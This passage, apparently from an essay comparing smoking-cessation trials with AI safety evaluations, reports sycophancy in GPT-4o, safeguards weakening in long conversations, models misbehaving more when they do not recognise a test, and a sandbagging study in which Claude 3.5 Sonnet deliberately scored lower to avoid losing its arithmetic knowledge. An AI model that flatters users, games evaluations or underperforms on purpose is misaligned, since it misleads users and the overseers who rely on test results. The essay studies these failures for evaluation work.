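later ratio = (s × q₁) / (s × q₀) = q₁ / q₀

later gain = s × q₁ − s × q₀ = s × (q₁ − q₀)

In the invented trial in the first section, 160 people per 1,000 quit with NRT and 100 with a placebo. If 30% of each group relapse, 112 and 70 are still not smoking. The risk ratio is still 1.6, but the number of extra quitters per 1,000 has dropped from 60 to 42.

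Etter and Stapleton conclude that about 30% of the benefit measured at 6 to 12 months is eventually lost. They describe this as overestimating the lifetime benefit by 30%, but the early figure is 40% to 50% higher than the lasting one. Most relapses after the one-year check happened within the next year or two, so Etter and Stapleton expect the remaining benefit to be permanent. Both had financial ties to makers of NRT, though this finding makes the products look less valuable.

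The two groups may not relapse at the same rate. The interval for the comparison runs from 0.78 to 1.59. At the top of that range, if 30% of placebo quitters relapsed, about 41% of NRT quitters would. The gain in the invented trial would then fall to 25 instead of 42. The 12 trials also had unusually good early results compared with Cochrane's average gain of about 6 quitters per 100. Perhaps researchers are keener to follow up with participants when a trial has worked.

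Late relapse does not explain why surveys find less benefit than trials, because the English surveys asked about quit attempts in roughly the past year and so also miss most late relapse. If survey quitters relapse at the same rate as trial quitters, the apparent gap for over-the-counter NRT shrinks from 3–5 quitters per 100 to about 2–3.5. There is less long-term evidence on people who use NRT without counselling. *Long-term effectiveness of mailed nicotine replacement therapy* (Kushnir, Selby and colleagues, 2017) describes a plan to follow up smokers five years after a trial posted NRT to them.

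### Long conversations

A chatbot's behaviour can get worse within a single conversation. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), published after reports of people using ChatGPT during acute crises, acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions wanting to die, then, many messages later, give an answer that breaks its rules. OpenAI said parts of the model's safety training "may degrade" as a conversation grows.

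Long conversations would be riskier even if the chance of harm per reply stayed constant, because they contain more replies. If each reply has a 0.1% chance of being harmful, a conversation with 5 replies has a 0.5% chance of containing a harmful one, and a conversation with 200 replies has an 18% chance. If the chance per reply rises during the conversation, the total risk is higher still. A test that uses only opening messages could estimate the initial 0.1% perfectly without detecting this rise.

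Two months later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported that the company's latest models stayed over 95% reliable in a new set of long conversations. OpenAI had picked scenarios in which models were likely to fail, so the failure rate in this test is not an estimate of how often ChatGPT fails in ordinary long conversations.

The next measurement is hard to compare with that one. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that an update improved safe responses in long conversations by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others, but it gives no starting rates. If "improved by 50%" means that safe responses became 1.5 times as common, the earlier rate can't have been above 67%. The new test was presumably much harder than the one with the 95% result.

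The same update addressed danger signs spread over separate conversations. A model now writes short "safety summaries" of earlier warning signs, which ChatGPT can consider when the person returns. In tests that ran across several conversations, safe responses from GPT-5.5 Instant improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. All these figures come from OpenAI's own tests.

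Deployment simulation includes long conversations in the same proportion as real use. But the earlier replies in those conversations come from the old model, so the simulation could miss a problem that builds up over several of the new model's own replies.

### Changes in the months after release

A model's behaviour can change from week to week without retraining, because the developer edits the system prompt and users ask for different things. Williams and colleagues compared how much the rates of misbehaviour varied while one GPT-5 model was in use with how much they changed between releases. The median variation was larger within a release than between releases, but in the categories that varied most, the changes between releases were larger.

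The comparison doesn't show that users matter more than models, because OpenAI updated system prompts and made other adjustments during the same periods, and Williams and colleagues could not separate the effects. Chance probably contributed as well. Their sample for the original GPT-5 has about 200,000 conversations over 14 weeks, or roughly 14,000 a week. A behaviour that occurs in 10 replies per 100,000 would appear once or twice in a typical week, so its weekly rate could easily double by chance.

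Williams and colleagues therefore advise replaying the most recent conversations available instead of a sample from several months. Their check on the GPT-5.4 forecasts covered only replies from 7 to 21 days after release, which in a smoking trial would still be early in a course of patches. A forecast that was accurate for those two weeks may not be accurate six months later.

### Approval instead of benefit

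Trials use abstinence from smoking at six months as a proxy for lifelong abstinence. This proxy exaggerates the benefit of treatment but correctly shows that there is one. In April 2025, OpenAI relied on a proxy that made a harmful change look beneficial.

OpenAI had updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces this to several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One was a new training reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

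Before release, the update did well on OpenAI's standard behaviour tests, none of which measured sycophancy. It also did well in an A/B test, in which OpenAI gave the new version to a small share of users and compared their reactions with other users'. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable test results and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

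The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and it changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. At the time, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time. That is only part of the problem. The company recognised the fault within two days of the full release, so it needed a different measure more than a longer test. The A/B test counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, and the company had just trained the model partly on such ratings. A good result was therefore likely whether or not the model was good for people, and a year of the same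 test might have given an equally favourable result.

OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to add a trial phase with volunteers in some cases. Like any volunteers, they would not be a representative sample of users, but they could report things that a rating button doesn't record.

### Models that keep learning

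OpenAI could undo the GPT-4o update because it was a single, separate change. That would be harder with a model that learned continuously from its users. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, examines this possibility. Today's models generally have fixed weights between updates, so people use the same model that was tested. With continual learning, the weights would change during use, and after six months people would be using a different model from the one that passed the tests.

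One of its examples is an imaginary coding assistant that refuses to help with hacking. Some users object that they are security professionals, and many of them are telling the truth. If the assistant learns from what satisfies users, it will gradually refuse less often, though nobody has attacked it or decided to relax the rules. The problem is the same as with GPT-4o, except that there is no release date at which someone could have stopped it.

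The obvious answer is to test the model repeatedly, but it could learn from the tests and might come to pass them without becoming safer. Other proposals include limits on how much a model may change before testers must examine it again, and logs of what it has learned. None of these is fully developed. In January 2026 the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative noted that continual learning had not arrived at scale for the most advanced models and might still be some time away.

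A chatbot that remembers a user's earlier conversations is a milder case. Its weights stay the same, but the text it works from grows. OpenAI found that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, which a test with a new account would not detect.

### What zero failures can show

The rarity of some failures is a separate problem from short follow-up, and NRT trials are little help with it because quitting is common enough to count. A trial with 1,000 people in each group will have about a hundred quitters even on placebo, but a developer worried about a catastrophic failure may test a model thousands of times without seeing one.

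Suppose a model fails with probability p in each test, and the tests are independent. The chance of no failures in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with seeing none, set that chance at 5% and solve for p:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If a test finds no failures in n tries, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n.

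| Tests with no failures | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures this allows in 100 million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | 4% | 4 million |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in 1 million | 300 |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 10 |

The first row uses the size of Gaikwad's English test, in which Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave no unsafe answers to 75 harmful requests. The last column shows how many failures the result can't rule out, not how many to expect.

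Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of 1 million conversations has about a 10% chance of containing at least one such failure (1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000). Nine times out of ten, the developer would not see the failure, would release the model, and would then have about ten such failures in the next 100 million conversations.

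The rule also assumes that the tests resemble real use and that someone notices every failure. If the grader catches only half of them, the limit doubles to 6/n. The tests also need to be independent, because a developer learns much less from 10,000 slight variations on 50 prompts than from 10,000 separate prompts.

An automated search for new kinds of misbehaviour needs a looser limit than the rule of three. Williams and colleagues assumed that their search would detect a new kind only if it appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds. With about 700,000 conversations, the search could rule out only behaviours more common than about 1 in 35,000, compared with about 1 in 230,000 under the rule of three. Their audit of real GPT-5.4 conversations found nothing new, but a behaviour just below their threshold could still occur more than 2,800 times in 100 million replies.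 The only evidence that the search works as assumed is that it would have caught one behaviour, calculator hacking, in an earlier model.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

Developers can't run 30 million tests for every kind of failure. One way to learn more from a smaller test is to estimate how likely each prompt is to cause a failure. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) do this in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a study led by Anthropic researchers. A model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so a prompt that draws a refusal in one test might draw a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries. The researchers call this chance the prompt's elicitation probability.

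They then look at how the highest elicitation probabilities grow as the number of prompts increases. In their data, the logarithm of the probability tends to follow a power law, so the logarithm's magnitude shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of prompts rises tenfold. In the invented example below, the factor is one half.

| How unusual the prompt is | Its chance of causing a failure | Source |
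|---|---|---|
| Riskiest 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 million (10⁻⁸) | Measured |
| Riskiest 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 (10⁻⁴) | Measured |
| Riskiest 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 (10⁻²) | Forecast |
| Riskiest 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 (10⁻¹) | Forecast |

A developer who tests 1,000 prompts would probably see no failures, but could still predict that one prompt in 100,000 would cause a failure 10% of the time. To make such predictions, Jones and colleagues fit a line to the ten riskiest prompts in the test. They justify this method with extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that describes how the largest values in a sample behave.

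To check the method, they had a model write 100,000 prompts asking for instructions to make each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 of the prompts to forecast how risky the riskiest of 10,000 to 90,000 others would be. The forecast was within a factor of 10 of the true figure 72% of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been very large. Forecasts that were too low, the worse kind of error for safety, made up 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts.

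Most of these tests measured the chance that the model would write one fixed harmful sentence, because a computer can calculate that without generating thousands of answers. A smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku counted any answer that contained a key piece of information. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the riskiest prompt would succeed more than half the time.

The method's main assumption is that test prompts and real prompts come from the same source. This was true in the experiments because the same model wrote both sets from the same instructions, but real attackers change their approach when one fails. The simulated deployments were also at most 1,000 times larger than the tests, while a popular chatbot handles billions of messages a day. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to that scale, but going from 1,000 prompts to a billion means extending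 the line by six powers of ten, twice as far as anyone has checked.

### Making rare failures common

The other approach is to make failures more frequent during the test and then correct for that. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) first showed why this is needed. They asked five small open models 313 harmful questions, each once with the model choosing the most likely word at every step, and then 10,000 times with the usual randomness.

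| Model | Questions with a harmful answer, one try | Questions with at least one harmful answer, 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The second model is the one that gave no unsafe answers to Gaikwad's 75 English requests. Part of the increase could come from mistakes by the AI judge that labelled the answers. If it wrongly flagged 1 harmless answer in 10,000, about 63% of questions would seem to have a harmful answer even if none did. The low figure for Olmo-3-7B suggests false alarms were rarer than that, at least for that model.

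Generating 10,000 answers to every question is expensive, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They make an unsafe copy of the model by altering its internal activity in a direction associated with harmful answers. They collect answers from the copy, and give each harmful one a weight equal to its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. The estimated failure rate is

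(1/k) × sum of the weights of the harmful answers

where k is the number of answers collected. Suppose the original gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries and the copy gives the same answer once in 10. Each harmful answer then has a weight of 0.001. Out of 500 answers from the copy, about 50 will be harmful, and the estimate is 50 × 0.001 / 500, or 1 in 10,000. With 500 answers from the original, the researchers would have only a 5% chance of seeing even one failure.

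The estimates generally matched those from 10,000 ordinary answers while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers. The method requires a copy that can produce every harmful answer the original can. If the copy rarely produces some of them, a few heavily weighted answers will dominate the estimate. Changing the model's internal activity also requires access to its parameters, so outside testers can't use the method on most commercial models. Angell and colleagues tested only single replies from small models that do not reason before answering.

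Their results also show that similar prompts can have very different failure rates. Phi-4 gave a harmful answer to a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes about once in a million tries. When another model reworded the question without trying to trick Phi-4, the riskiest of 25 versions drew a harmful answer 19% of the time. The researchers accurately predicted the worst cases among 70% of such rewordings from estimates for the other 30%. This was an easy test, because the larger group was only a little over twice the size of the smaller one and contained rewordings of the same questions.

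A developer could apply the same idea to conversations instead of answers. Suppose 1 conversation in 1,000 touches on a dangerous subject, and the once-in-10-million failure happens only in those. Within that group it happens once in 10,000 conversations, so testing 30,000 of them would give a 95% chance of seeing it, compared with 30 million chosen at random. The developer would then divide the failure rate by 1,000 to get the rate for all conversations. Williams and colleagues suggest this as a future improvement to deployment simulation. The method depends on knowing which subjects lead to the failure. If it comes up in requests for recipes, a test that concentrates on dangerous subjects is less likely to find it than a random sample of the same size.

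Neither Jones's nor Angell's team compared its forecasts with what happened after a real release. OpenAI did, but only for behaviours that occurred at least a few times in 100,000 replies, and even then one forecast was 21 times too low. Checking a forecast of a once-in-10-million failure would be far harder. In 100 million conversations, there would be about ten real failures, but a grader that wrongly flagged 1 harmless conversation in 10,000 would also raise about 10,000 false alarms.

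## Tests of dangerous abilities can err in either direction

Free patches, clear instructions and motivated volunteers help NRT work better in a trial than in ordinary use. When testers check whether an AI model can help someone make a weapon or break into a computer network, they also create favourable conditions, for example by supplying equipment and switching off safeguards. In both cases, the true effect under test conditions, T, should be larger than the true effect in practice, F. Suppose a product adds 6 successes per 100 attempts in a test and 3 in practice. Relying on the test would then double the apparent benefit if the successes are people quitting smoking, or the apparent danger if they are break-ins.

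The nicotine comparison therefore predicts that tests of dangerous abilities will make models look more dangerous than they are, whereas people usually suspect that AI evaluations make models look safer than they are. A large laboratory trial fits this prediction, but testers can also miss abilities a model has.

### Novices in a real laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report this uplift trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. They randomly gave 77 of them access to AI models as well as the internet. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked.

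Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They worked alone, with harmless materials, on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the techniques or told them which supplies to use. The staff who assessed their samples did not know which group each sample came from.

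The main outcome was completing all three core tasks, which were cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three. The table gives risk ratios, and a ratio above 1 means the AI group did better.

| Outcome | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 1.05 | 0.89 to 1.25 |
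| Cell culture | 1.25 | 0.97 to 1.62 |
| Molecular cloning | 0.85 | 0.42 to 1.69 |
| Virus production | 1.54 | 0.72 to 3.29 |
| Measuring RNA | 1.58 | 0.57 to 4.43 |

None of these differences is statistically significant. Cell culture came closest, with success rates of 68.8% with AI and 55.3% without. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%. That difference is significant, but Hong and colleagues made several such comparisons without adjusting for their number. The AI group also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner, and a larger share of it reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. After the trial, the researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by 1.42, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62.

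So few people finished the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. It had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted success rates of 27% with AI and 12% without, a gain of 15 percentage points and a risk ratio of 2.25. The trial's interval for the difference runs from −9.9 to +6.9 points, which rules out the 15-point gain, but the trial does not rule out a risk ratio of 2.25. NRT trials can also miss real effects when few participants would quit unaided.

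The trial's funding is a reason for some caution. One of the three funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, and a finding of little danger suits those companies. The Forum also had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication. But the researchers registered the trial before it began, and the funders had no authority over its design.

### Why written tests gave a different impression

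At the time of the trial, leading models already outscored experts on demanding biology benchmarks. They also helped novices a great deal with tasks done entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The paper describes novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate (interval 2.63 to 6.87), but this appears to be an odds ratio, since 17% is about 3.5 times 5%. An increase of 3.5 times is still above the whole range that Hong and colleagues estimated for a typical laboratory task, though the comparison is rough because the two studies used different people and tasks.

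The trial suggests several reasons for the difference. Models often gave participants incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong supplies for molecular cloning, and a novice may not know enough to notice these errors. Medical chatbot users had similar trouble recognising good advice. Some skills are also hard to learn from text, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, people using AI came to think it helped them less, and people without it became more convinced it would have helped.

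Hong and colleagues caution against using their result as a worst-case estimate. The participants mainly used Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5, o3 and other models available in June 2025. GPT-5 became available in the fifth week, and Claude Opus 4.1 four days before the study ended. The result therefore does not cover later models such as GPT-5.5, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra, or specialised biology tools that make fewer mistakes with DNA sequences. It also doesn't cover people with laboratory training, who could spot more of a model's errors and might benefit more from its help.

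### A simulated network with safeguards off

The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports a far more alarming result from a more recent test, an attack on a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 that finished, without human help. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, failed every time.

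Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median time was 15.4 hours, at a cost of $168. The five hours in the headline was its fastest run.

Twelve successes in twelve attempts are compatible with a true success rate as low as 78%, by the calculation behind the rule of three. That uncertainty matters less than the difference between the test and a real attack. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) summarises the main test conditions, not all of which favoured the model.

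| Condition | Likely effect on the success rate |
|---|---|
| Testers switched off the model's cyber safeguards | Raises it |
| No security team watched the network or responded | Raises it |
| A setup error gave the model extra access at the start | Raises it |
| The network followed many standard defensive practices | Lowers it, compared with weakly defended companies |
| The model had no internet access | Probably lowers it |
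| The network was small, with no cloud systems or real users | Unclear, with fewer ways in but less to search |

The setup error matters because the model began roughly where an attacker would be after getting a foothold. The test is therefore better evidence that the model can take over a network from inside than that it can break in. AISI plans to test the two abilities separately. The lack of human defenders is a longstanding limitation. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) lists poor representation of defensive monitoring among the weaknesses of the puzzle-style tests that the institute used before it built whole networks.

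Results also depend on the target. The security company Irregular set GPT-6 Astra challenges on real software and hardware. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones, 39% of the hard ones and none at the highest level, "Elite". These tasks differ too much from AISI's to compare directly, but they show that a perfect record on one network doesn't mean the model can break into every system.

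### Why testers want an upper limit

Testers remove safeguards because a failure under favourable conditions is informative. If a model can't take over a network with its refusals switched off and nobody defending, it is unlikely to do so in a harder setting. Nicotine replacement trials similarly set an upper limit on the benefit to expect in everyday use. A success is harder to interpret, because the model may not succeed once the safeguards and defenders are back.

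Testing with safeguards on would also make a low score hard to interpret. The model might lack the ability, or a filter might have blocked it, and an attacker may find a way round the filter. A developer needs to know the underlying ability to decide how strong the safeguards must be.

Companies base decisions on whether such tests can rule out a dangerous ability. Before GPT-6 Astra's release, OpenAI announced that early results were strong enough that it could not rule out "Critical", the top level of cyber risk in its safety framework, and it increased its testing of safeguards. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies had already added safeguards to new models in 2025, after testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices trying to make biological weapons. Hong's trial found no significant help from models of that year, but this does not show that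 those companies were wrong. They had to decide before anyone had run such a trial, and the trial was too small to rule out a substantial relative effect.

AISI describes its network result as "a floor, not a ceiling". The result is a lower limit on the model's ability, because more time or better tools might let it do more. But the released version has safeguards, so the result is closer to an upper limit on what a member of the public could do to the same network with that version.

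### When testers miss what a model can do

How well a test measures the upper limit of a model's abilities depends on how well the testers draw out its best performance, which AI researchers call elicitation. A nicotine patch delivers the same dose whoever runs the trial, but a model's score depends on its instructions, its tools and how long it is allowed to work. If elicitation is poor, the model looks safer than it is.

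Tests commonly restrict the number of tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in February 2026 AISI estimated the length of security tasks that models could complete with 80% reliability using at most 2.5 million tokens. In tests on an earlier simulated network, "The Last Ones", AISI let some models use up to 100 million, 40 times as many. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on the newer network may also reflect the test's limits, since AISI acknowledges that the model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

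Even a well-run test soon goes out of date. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of tasks that AI models could complete was doubling every 8 months. Three months later, it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months. Task length would grow 2.8-fold in a year at the first rate and 5.9-fold at the second. Newer models then exceeded the projections.

The same model can also improve. According to the AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps of The Last Ones in 3 of 10 tries. A later version did so in 6 of 10, as *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports. With so few attempts, chance could easily explain the difference. The later version also solved a simulated industrial control system that no earlier model had solved, which is better evidence of improvement.

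Such gains don't always require a new model. Bengio and colleagues observe that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after a model's initial training, including letting it use more computing power for each answer. Someone could therefore get more out of a released model than its testers did. Testers can partly allow for this by running a model with several token limits. If its score is still rising at the highest limit, they should treat that score as a lower bound on its ability. They can also count completed steps, which shows progress before a model first finishes the whole task. Mythos Preview averaged 22 of the 32 steps across its first ten attempts, and the next best model averaged 16 without ever finishing.

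### Models that underperform on purpose

A model might also deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. In a December 2024 paper, *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming*, Meinke and colleagues at Apollo Research gave models an arithmetic test along with documents describing what would happen afterward. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 99% of the questions right when the documents gave it a reason to do well, but only 34% when they indicated that a high score would lead its developers to remove its knowledge of arithmetic. Some other models showed smaller drops or none.

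*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a study led by AISI, examined whether testers could catch a model hiding its abilities. One team trained some models to do this, and a second team could not reliably identify them. Training these models on a single correct demonstration of the task consistently restored their full performance. But it sometimes improved ordinary models too, so a higher score afterwards did not prove that a model had been holding back.

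In both studies, researchers created the conditions for underperformance, so neither estimates how often it happens in real evaluations. The risk is greater if models can recognise tests, since a model could then underperform only when its score matters. Testers who took the 34% at face value would have underestimated Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy by almost two thirds.

### Prompts collected from past failures

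Tests of behaviour also exaggerate danger when developers build them from prompts that previously caused failures, as the results of OpenAI's Challenging Prompts showed. Such a test can also make a model look safer than before even though it hasn't changed. Suppose that 1 request in 1,000 is risky and draws a harmful answer 20% of the time, while any other request draws one 0.01% of the time. Out of a million requests, about 200 risky ones and 100 ordinary ones get a harmful answer. If the developer reruns those 300 prompts on the same model, only about 40 get a harmful answer again.

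The developer chose these 300 prompts because the model had failed on all of them, so the failure rate started at 100%. It fell to 13% on the second run although the model had not changed. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. If the developer had retrained the model between the two runs, it might have wrongly credited the training for the drop. To avoid this, it should do fresh runs of the old and new models on the same prompts. Even then, the comparison can favour the new model if the prompts were chosen from the old model's failures.

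These prompts usually exaggerate the harm rate, but they don't set an upper limit on it, because they are collected from old failures and cover only problems someone has already found. For instance, GPT-5.4's perfect score on extremism did not mean the problem had disappeared.

### The likely error in each type of test

The table lists the tests discussed here and in earlier sections. "Too dangerous" means the test makes a model look more dangerous than it is in use, and "too safe" means the test makes it look safer.

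| Type of test | Likely error | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Biology questions and computer-based tasks | Too dangerous, as a guide to what novices can do in a laboratory | AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17% on a computer, but Hong and colleagues found no significant gain in completing the core laboratory tasks |
| Laboratory trial with novices | Too safe for newer models and more skilled users | Models have improved since mid-2025, but no comparable trial has measured the difference |
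| Simulated network attack with safeguards off | Too dangerous for the public version against a defended network | The test conditions reported by the AI Security Institute, with no matching measurement from real use |
| Ability test with tight limits or weak tools | Too safe | A later version of Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts instead of 3, though chance could explain this |
| Ability test on a model that underperforms deliberately | Too safe | Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 99% to 34% in an artificial setting |
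| Prompts chosen because they caused failures | Too dangerous for common problems, too safe for problems nobody has found | GPT-5.4's harm rates were about 60 to 1,230 times those in ordinary use for four types of content, but zero for two others |
| Behaviour test that the model recognises | Usually too safe | Models misbehaved more in two experiments that reduced their awareness of being tested |
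| Replay of real conversations | Slightly too safe | The forecast total for GPT-5.4 was about 15% below the rate observed after release |
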